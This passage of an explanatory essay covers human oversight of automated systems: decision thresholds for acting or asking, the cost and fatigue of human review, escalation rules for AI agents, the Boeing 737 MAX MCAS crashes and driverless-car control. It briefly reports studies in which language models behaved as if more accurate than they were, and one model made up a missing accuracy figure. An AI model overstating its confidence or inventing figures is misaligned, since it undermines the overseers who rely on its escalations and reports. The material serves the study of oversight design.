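- u(¬A,G) = 0.4: the assistant does nothing, and the user makes the appointment by hand.
- u(¬A,¬G) = 1: the assistant does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

If p is the probability that the user wants the meeting, the expected utilities are:

Acting: p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

Doing nothing: p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

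Acting becomes the better choice above the value of p at which the two are equal. Solving for that value, which Horvitz calls p*, gives:

p* = H / (H + W), where H = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) and W = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)

H is the harm an unwanted action does compared with doing nothing, and W is the good a wanted action does. Here H is 1 and W is 0.6, so p* is 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%. By the same formula, someone who sets the threshold at 95% treats the harm of one unwanted appointment as equal to the good of 19 wanted ones.

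The assistant can also ask. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but less convenient than having a wanted one added automatically. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if the user wants the meeting and 0.8 if not. Asking then beats doing nothing when 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) is greater than 0.4p + (1 − p), which means p is above about 29%. Acting beats asking when p is greater than 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), which means p is above about 89%. The assistant should therefore do nothing below the first threshold, ask between the two, and act above the second.

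Asking is the best choice in the middle range only if the question bothers the user little. If the user is so busy that asking is worth only 0.7 and 0.5, both thresholds move to 62.5% and the assistant never gains by asking. Horvitz expected the utilities to change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the assistant fails to help. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

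LookOut also made its mistakes less disruptive. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. It waited longer before offering help with a long message, because Horvitz had found from timing data that users wanted to read first. The paper does not test whether the thresholds served users better than a simpler rule would have.

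### When a review is worth its cost

Horvitz's calculation concerns what the user wants, but a person asked to approve an action may also fail to notice that it is harmful. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong.

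The same approach can show whether an action should wait for approval. It uses six quantities:

- q is the probability that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- d is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer notices and stops.
- c is the cost of a review, including the delay.
- f is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks.
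- B is the cost of wrongly blocking one.

Without a review, the expected loss is q·L. With a review, the organisation pays c, still loses L when the reviewer misses a harmful action, and sometimes loses B. The expected cost is then c + q·(1 − d)·L + (1 − q)·f·B. Review costs less than no review when:

q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·B

Suppose software pays a company's suppliers, and 1% of its payments are wrong. A wrong payment costs the company £2,000 on average. A clerk's check costs £3, and the clerk wrongly holds up 2% of good payments, which costs £50 each time. The right-hand side is £3 + 0.99 × 0.02 × £50, which equals £3.99. The table shows how the answer changes with the detection rate and the loss.

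| Case | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review | Result per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk catches 80% of wrong payments | £16.00 | £3.99 | Saves £12.01 |
| Clerk catches 15% | £3.00 | £3.99 | Loses £0.99 |
| Clerk catches 80%, but the bank can recall most wrong payments, so the average loss is £200 | £1.60 | £3.99 | Loses £2.39 |

The clerk has to catch about 20% of wrong payments for the check to be worth paying for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approving an AI coding agent's commands caught only 13.6% of dangerous ones.

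Reversibility lowers L only if someone notices the mistake while they can still undo it, so a company that relies on recalling payments must also reconcile its accounts promptly. L should still include the cost of the recall and any harm done in the meantime.

An automated check has its own values of d, f and c. Suppose one costs almost nothing to run, catches 60% of wrong payments and wrongly holds up 4% of good ones. It would save £12.00 − £1.98, or £10.02 per payment, which is slightly less than the attentive clerk saves but far more than the inattentive one does. A company therefore can't choose between a clerk and software without measuring how well its clerks check payments.

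### Attention as a limited budget

The inequality treats each review as if it had no effect on the others, but a clerk who checks more payments may give each one less attention. Suppose the clerk would catch 80% of wrong payments with hardly any to check, and each review added to the day lowers the detection rate for all of them by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss on an unchecked payment is £20 (1% of £2,000), so n reviews a day save, in pounds:

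n × [20 × (0.8 − 0.001n) − 3.99] = 12.01n − 0.02n²

The saving peaks at about £1,800 a day with 300 reviews and has almost disappeared by 600. But a manager who judged payments one at a time would keep adding reviews until about the 600th, because until then each review still prevents more than £3.99 of losses. The manager would overlook how much each new review weakens all the others. The company would do better to check about 300 payments, starting with those that are most likely to be wrong or would lose the most money.

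Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan penalised letting a catastrophic action through 50 times as heavily as a needless review. With a reviewer who never tired or made mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything for review. Turan then modelled a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 reviews and loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. With this reviewer, the safest policy was to send 64% of actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was sent. Turan did not fit this fatigue curve to real people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way.

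*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether their code improved. Some of the extra approvals may have been deserved, so the study does not show whether detection fell, or by how much.

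Detection also depends on how often there is anything to detect. People searching images such as baggage scans miss rare targets more often than common ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% in a wide range of tasks. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. If people approve actions in the same way as they search images, d and f in the inequality would both fall as q falls. Making software safer would then reduce the value of reviewing it for two reasons, because there would be fewer errors to catch and the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

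Short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback on accuracy have made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. A company could try this by planting known errors among the clerk's payments. The planted errors would also let it measure d, which is necessary because a tired reviewer's approvals look the same as a careful one's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

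Fatigue is only part of the problem, since reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect on the user's files clear. Showing fewer prompts might help in the first group, but the second needed prompts that explained what the command would do.

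One person may also supervise several agents at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that each lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or continue with other parts of their task. They proved that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. An agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask earlier, since it can continue while it waits. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18–31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

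### Simpler rules for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, websites and programs, so it must repeatedly decide whether to act, ask or hold back. Designers usually propose simpler rules for this than the inequality. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents and people, makes an agent contact a person when its confidence in the next action is too low, when the action has irreversible effects, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a similar rule: the agent escalates (hands the decision to a person) if success is unlikely, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds the budget.

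Low confidence roughly corresponds to a high q, and irreversibility to a high L. The inequality multiplies q by L, but under these rules either low confidence or irreversibility is enough to require review. Sending a routine email is irreversible, so under a strict reading a person would have to approve every one. If one email in a thousand is wrong and the mistake costs £5, a perfect reviewer would save half a penny per email. A somewhat doubtful action that could do expensive but repairable damage might meet none of the conditions, even though a review would be worthwhile. The rules also leave out d, so they would send the same actions to an exhausted reviewer as to a fresh one.

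But they are right to treat irreversible steps as special. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an irreversible step can remove options for the rest of the task, so a person's help is most useful just before it. An agent that waits for more evidence that it needs help may ask too late.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that uses less of the reviewer's attention. The system blocks some dangerous actions outright, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The blocks are interlocks, which Shneiderman also recommends. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose that developers write human checkpoints into an application's specification in advance. A fixed checkpoint is less flexible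 than a threshold, but it works even if the agent is wrong about its chance of success.

Agents often misjudge when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent whose human supervisor is always right should escalate if its probability of being correct is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. The researchers gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple statistical tool was on similar cases. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. Two other models escalated so readily that the estimate was above 100%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy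 figures, in 66% of 304 comparisons the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

Telling Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that a mistake was four times as bad as asking raised its share of right choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Also letting it reason at length raised this to 78.8%. Training it to work through the cost calculation raised it to almost 100%, but when the model wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of the eight models in this study, so their thresholds may be quite different. A designer would still have to measure them, because neither size nor maker predicted a model's threshold in this study.

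Rules of this kind also rely on the agent to ask. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that chooses whether to act or ask while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change an action only if the agent asks. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone more often cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The designer has to set the costs and penalties so that those conditions hold. In their tests with realistic tools, the arrangement reduced safety violations, but a second language model stood in for the person.

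### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

Assuming that the reviewer is always right makes the threshold too high. If the reviewer is right with probability r, asking costs c + (1 − r)·L on average. Acting costs (1 − p)·L on average for an agent that is right with probability p, so the agent should ask if p is below r − c/L. With the same cost ratio of four, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 60%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives this rule for a junior AI agent that can escalate to a senior one. The paper also includes the cost of the steps the junior agent still has to take, which makes early escalation more attractive.

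Researchers who study "learning to defer" train a model both to answer and to decide which cases to pass to an expert. In the basic version, the model passes a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right. The model should therefore sometimes keep even its most uncertain cases. If it has a 60% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and a radiologist has a 55% chance, it should keep the scan.

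Most of this research has assumed that an expert's accuracy stays constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This drop would raise f in the approval calculation. Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's recent results to estimate their current reliability. This is harder in practice than in training, because the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases that it has passed to the expert and someone has later checked.

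Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead track how many cases the expert has handled. In their model, the expert's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period and then declines. Passing on a case now therefore affects how well the expert will handle later ones, which the clerk's manager overlooked. In tests with simulated experts, both systems made better decisions than methods that assume constant accuracy. These results support tracking a reviewer's accuracy, but a hospital would need data on its own staff before using either system.

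### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality is only as reliable as the estimates put into it. A company that makes thousands of similar payments can estimate q from its records, but an agent doing something new has no such records. The probability of a rare disaster is especially hard to estimate. If an action could lose £10 million, the expected loss is £1,000 at a probability of 1 in 10,000 but only £10 at 1 in a million, and few organisations could tell those probabilities apart. People may also disagree about which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately, with one labelling 87 actions safe and another only 45. When the estimates are this uncertain, a designer can at least check whether the answer changes across the plausible values. If it does, limiting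 the possible loss may be wiser than relying on the calculation.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Horvitz's utilities are the user's, which is reasonable for a calendar. But if an agent published a stranger's medical records, a company that estimated L from its own accounts would leave out most of the harm. Even if the company included that harm, its savings could still outweigh the stranger's loss in the total. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that the people affected by an agent may never have delegated anything to it. They argue that these people need separate ways to learn what happened, contest it and obtain a remedy.

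Some decisions need a person however accurate the machine is. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the right to human intervention in European data protection law. The inequality has no term for such a right, so it cannot be used to decide whether a benefits office may remove the clerks who hear from refused applicants.

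## Boeing's 737 MAX: automation that assumed a pilot would catch its errors

Whether to rely on human oversight depends on how often people catch the errors. Boeing's safety assessment of its 737 MAX airliner assumed that pilots would reliably catch a particular software error. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### What the software did

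The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls (loses lift). Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for adding it: US rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and the MAX had to handle so much like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training.

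MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail whose angle tends to raise or lower the nose. Pilots can adjust the stabiliser, or "trim", using electric switches on the control wheel. They can also raise the nose by pulling back on the control column, which moves panels behind the stabiliser. Two cutout switches disconnect the stabiliser's motor, after which pilots have to trim by turning a separate wheel by hand.

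According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the angle really was high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, which reduced the angle, and then returned the stabiliser to its original position. If the sensor was faulty, the reading could stay high whatever the aircraft did. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but this also reset it, so it pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

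Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° after low-speed flight tests. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27° per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. Two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any electric nose-down trim, but on the MAX Boeing disabled this function whenever MCAS was operating.

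### Two crashes and an earlier escape

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, the control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall and continued until Jakarta. MCAS began to push the nose down once the flaps were retracted. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain eventually used the cutout switches. By then MCAS had activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches.

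The next morning, a different crew flew Lion Air flight 610 in the same aircraft. The column shook again, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer struggled to find. Meanwhile, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up, but did not tell the first officer that this was necessary. When the first officer took over, he trimmed too briefly to undo each MCAS command. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (about 47 kg) of force, but the aircraft hit the Java Sea about a minute after the handover. All 189 people on board died.

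Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right one showed about 15°. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the left sensor's vane.

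MCAS commanded the nose down four times on this flight. The crew appear to have used the cutout switches after the second command, since the third did not move the stabiliser. But they had not fully corrected the earlier movements, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data show two short nose-up trims by the pilots about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the pilots could not stop the dive, although they pulled with a force of up to 110 pounds (50 kg). All 157 people on board died.

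### Pilots as part of the safety case

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing rated mistaken activation in normal flight as "major". A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. The lower rating let Boeing rely on a single sensor and skip two detailed analyses of how failures could arise and spread.

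The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, pull back on the column, and promptly trim away the extra force. Boeing also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. It followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots would respond within three seconds.

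KNKT roughly estimated how much this assumption mattered. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 MAX aircraft had flown 2,000 hours each with two sensors, which gives one failure in a million sensor-hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. One failure is weak evidence of a rate, and earlier records suggest that the sensors were more reliable, with 25 stall warnings around take-off, mostly caused by sensor faults, in over 240 million flight hours on 737s. But if the true rate was anywhere near KNKT's estimate, a single sensor was acceptable only because of the assumption about pilots.

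Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator, but the test left out much of what made the real failure hard to handle. Pilots felt the stabiliser move, but without the shaking column or the conflicting speeds and altitudes that a faulty sensor would also cause. The stabiliser moved by only 0.6° in the test, and Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5°. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one with the trim.

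The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation, so in that sense the three-second assumption was correct. But he was responding to the force on the column, and MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he trimmed. The movement also differed from a typical runaway stabiliser because it stopped when he trimmed and started again after a pause. Pilots could normally hear the trim wheel turning, but the noise of the shaking column may have masked the sound.

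The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, reasoning that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed. The pilots were therefore on the loop, responsible for stopping a system that nobody had told them about. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing had intended every MAX to have the alert, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display.

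The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a warning inside Boeing, where a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and considered the result "catastrophic". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. They blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But KNKT and the NTSB also found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been wrong.

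The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess any design that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, taking into account every alert that might occur at once. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions, write them into its rules and inform regulators abroad. The remaining recommendations were for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound together. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

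### Too much automation or a badly engineered system?

Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly, but its designers mistakenly thought that pilots would easily deal with it. Shneiderman attributes the crashes to excessive automation by designers who believed that MCAS could not fail, although Boeing's assessment shows that they considered failure possible. He is right that the manual left MCAS out and that pilots had no training in overriding it, and both omissions made the Lion Air crew's task harder.

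The rival explanation is that Boeing built a badly engineered system and the FAA certified it. Shneiderman mentions the reliance on a single sensor as an additional problem, but on this view it is central, because a comparison with the other sensor would have revealed the fault on both flights. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, and Boeing did not update an important safety document when it raised the limit to 2.5°. KNKT concluded that some FAA specialists may therefore not have known about the change.

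The Ethiopian crash supports the rival explanation. By then, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The crew seem to have used this manual override, but they still could not recover. More information and an override were therefore not enough, at least in the form these pilots received them.

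Even so, pilots' control mattered. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight survived because they could disconnect the motor. If Boeing had kept the function that let pilots stop nose-down trim by pulling on the column, the crews' natural reaction would have stopped MCAS. But that function would also have stopped MCAS near a real stall, when a pilot might be pulling back too hard and MCAS was meant to act. Giving pilots more control therefore also required making the software better at recognising a real stall.

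KNKT's nine contributing factors also include the faulty repair, the incomplete report after the previous flight, and the crew's handling of the emergency. The engineering explanation better accounts for how the emergency began, while Shneiderman's explains why the people who were supposed to stop it had so little chance.

### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) separately addressed the single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset. The table lists the main changes and whether each improved the automation or the pilots' ability to control it.

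| Change | How it works | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | MCAS compares both readings and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much | Automation |
| Cross-checking | The two flight computers check each other's commands to the stabiliser | Automation |
| No repeated commands | MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high | Both |
| Smaller total movement | MCAS cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to control the nose with the column alone | Pilots' control |
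| Working sensor alert | Every MAX warns pilots when the two sensors disagree | Pilots' understanding |
| New manuals and checklists | Pilots can read what MCAS does and how to respond to a fault | Pilots' understanding |
| Simulator training | Pilots practise dealing with MCAS and related failures | Pilots' understanding and skill |

Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, because their readings differed by about 21° on one flight and 59° on the other. When only two sensors disagree, there is no way to determine from their readings which one is wrong, so MCAS has to switch itself off. This follows Bainbridge's rule that a system should shut itself down when doing so is simple and has minor consequences. Losing MCAS for one flight adds little risk, since an airliner rarely gets close to a stall.

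The limits on repetition and movement protect the pilots if the comparison fails, for example when both sensors are wrong in the same way. These limits are interlocks, but unlike most of Shneiderman's examples, they block the machine's mistakes instead of a person's. A single limited push also gives the pilots much more time to work out what is happening.

The redesign still relies on pilots to decide which instruments to trust when a faulty sensor makes the control column shake and the airspeed readings disagree. But they no longer have to do this while repeatedly undoing the software's commands.

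### Showing that a person can be the safeguard

Anyone who names a person as the safeguard should show that the person can notice the problem, understand it and act in time. Both accident crews noticed that the nose was going down. The Lion Air crew did not work out why, and nothing in the cockpit indicated the cause. The Ethiopian crew apparently understood enough to disconnect the motor, but did so before fully correcting the stabiliser. A test that measured only how quickly pilots reacted would have missed both problems.

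A rough calculation shows how reliable the pilots had to be. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The crash rate is roughly the sensor failure rate multiplied by the share of crews who fail to recover. To meet the standard, no more than one crew in 1,000 can fail to recover if the sensor fails once in a million hours, as KNKT estimated. The lower sensor failure rate in the older records would allow one or two in 100. Of the three crews who faced the failure in service, two crashed. Three flights are too few to measure how often crews recover, but they make a rate of 98% or more very hard to believe.

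Boeing could have tested for this problem by simulating the complete failure for ordinary airline pilots without telling them in advance, including every alert, the full 2.5° of movement and repeated activations. KNKT notes that test pilots, who normally have exceptional skill, demonstrated that the aircraft met the rules. If too many ordinary pilots failed, Boeing could have changed the software, alerts or training and tested again. Without such evidence, a designer should not lower a failure's rating because a person might catch it. KNKT similarly concluded that Boeing should have continued to treat false sensor readings as hazardous, because it had not given pilots the necessary training or guidance.

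## Driverless cars: dividing control task by task

Boeing relied on trained pilots to correct its software, while many car makers rely on ordinary drivers, who have far less training and may have only a second or two to react. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving they do. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or speed. A level 2 car can handle both at once, but the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any time. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions without constant supervision, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when alerted. Level 4 cars need no supervision within certain areas and conditions. Level 5 cars, which nobody has built yet, would need no supervision anywhere.

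A level 2 driver is on the loop, doing the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge doubted people could do well. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports the same problem and adds that many drivers trust the technology too much.

The Tesla driver in the fatal 2016 crash had this supervising role. The NTSB, in a report that Shneiderman quotes, called the crash an example of what can happen when a company introduces automation "without adequate consideration of the human element". Shneiderman thinks the name Autopilot suggests that Tesla's system can do more than it can, and that its designers let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. By 2020 Tesla said the technology was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but cautioned that its current features needed active supervision.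 A company that relies on drivers to supervise should show that they do, and a warning they can ignore is poor evidence of that.

An SAE level also describes the whole car, so it reveals little about who should make any particular decision. PAVE's *A User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* adds that the levels confuse the public, largely because they reflect an engineer's view of the car instead of the driver's.

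### Five tasks instead of one level

In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) proposes dividing driving into tasks and deciding how much control the driver needs over each. He says there are dozens of such tasks and gives five examples.

| Task | Who should control it, according to Shneiderman |
|---|---|
| Choosing and changing the route | Mostly the person, though automation can show the options |
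| Responding to emergency vehicles | The person, entirely |
| Parking | Mostly automation |
| Controlling speed | The person, who can use cruise control to maintain it |
| Staying in lane | Automation alone, in some circumstances |

His strongest claim is that emergency vehicles require "full human control". He argues that they operate in unpredictable circumstances, and that a driver may have to follow hand signals or spoken orders from the police.

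Shneiderman is less certain about whether cars should limit their drivers' speed. A car that refused to go more than 20 mph over the limit would save many lives, but it would slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital. He asks whether the reader would buy such a car and does not answer the question himself.

The list is more useful to a designer than an SAE level because it identifies the decisions a driver needs to make. But the tasks do not stay separate on the road. Suppose a car has kept its lane and speed automatically for an hour when an ambulance approaches from behind. Under Shneiderman's division, the driver must suddenly take full control after a long period with little to do, which is the same problem level 2 drivers face.

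Shneiderman suggests using AI to keep such drivers engaged and to alert them. A car can alert its driver to an ambulance only if it can recognise one. A car that did this reliably could probably also slow down and pull over without help, which would leave the driver with the harder job of understanding what a police officer wants.

### Control over seconds, hours and weeks

The five tasks illustrate Shneiderman's broader scheme of four types of control. In the first, "degree of control", people choose how much automated help they want. For example, drivers can decide whether to use automatic parking. He prefers this idea to levels of automation because cruise control gives drivers both more automation and better control of their speed.

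Under shared control, the person and the computer handle different parts of a job. A driver using satellite navigation chooses the destination and departure time, and the software suggests routes based on the traffic. The driver can then choose the shortest route, the most scenic one or one that avoids a particular road.

People can also have control over different time frames. Shneiderman identifies four on an airliner:

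- Automatic systems control the engines every millisecond.
- Pilots control the aircraft from minute to minute.
- Ground controllers and airline managers make hourly decisions about speed, altitude and changes to the flight plan.
- Airline managers decide on maintenance from week to week, using flight recorder data from each aircraft and from all aircraft of the same design.

NASA divides control of its Mars rovers in a similar way. The rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while staff on Earth deal with equipment failures and choose where the rovers explore.

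Shneiderman expects the division of control to change as devices improve. Early automatic gearboxes performed poorly, and engineers took decades to make them generally better than people at changing gear. Drivers can still take control on steep hills or icy roads.

The time frames are the most helpful part of the scheme for driverless cars, because someone who cannot affect what a car does in the next second may still decide whether it runs the next day. They also show how control can fail. In the Lion Air case, a mistake in slow, routine maintenance left the pilots with only minutes to solve an emergency.

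### A car with no driver

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its level 4 cars now provide more than half a million rides a week. In 2020, Shneiderman wrote that the vision of passengers reading or sleeping while a car drove them safely might overstate what was possible within a decade.

The passenger chooses a destination, and the software does the driving, which includes controlling speed, keeping to the lane and responding to emergency vehicles. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, so the parent with the injured child would need another way to get there faster.

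Waymo also employs remote staff, whom a car can contact in an unusual or difficult situation for information that helps it interpret its surroundings. In its explanation of the service, Waymo describes this help as advice to the car and does not mention staff driving a car remotely or stopping one that has not contacted them. It adds that an independent audit found the service follows industry best practice.

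In this arrangement, remote staff can help only when the car's software flags that it is uncertain. If the software confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it sends no request for help. The language models that misjudged when to escalate had the same problem. To catch confident mistakes, remote staff would need to watch the cars continuously and be able to stop them, which would cost more and bring back the problem of staying alert.

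Waymo and its regulators set limits on the whole fleet. Waymo decides where to offer rides and tests each new version of its software against its own safety criteria before releasing it. In California, it also needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict where the cars operate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, collects crash reports and can require corrective action.

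### How often Waymo's cars crash

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives the number of these crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
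| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The overall rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers. These totals include every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The difference was smaller in rear-end crashes (88 compared with 169).

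Waymo counted its own crashes using the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it used police records and estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties, then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human crash rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32%, that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the correction does not explain most of the difference.

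Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also less frequent for Waymo, by 82%. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, so this comparison helps account for Waymo's cars sometimes travelling empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent; Waymo had about three, compared with an expected 58. Waymo has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

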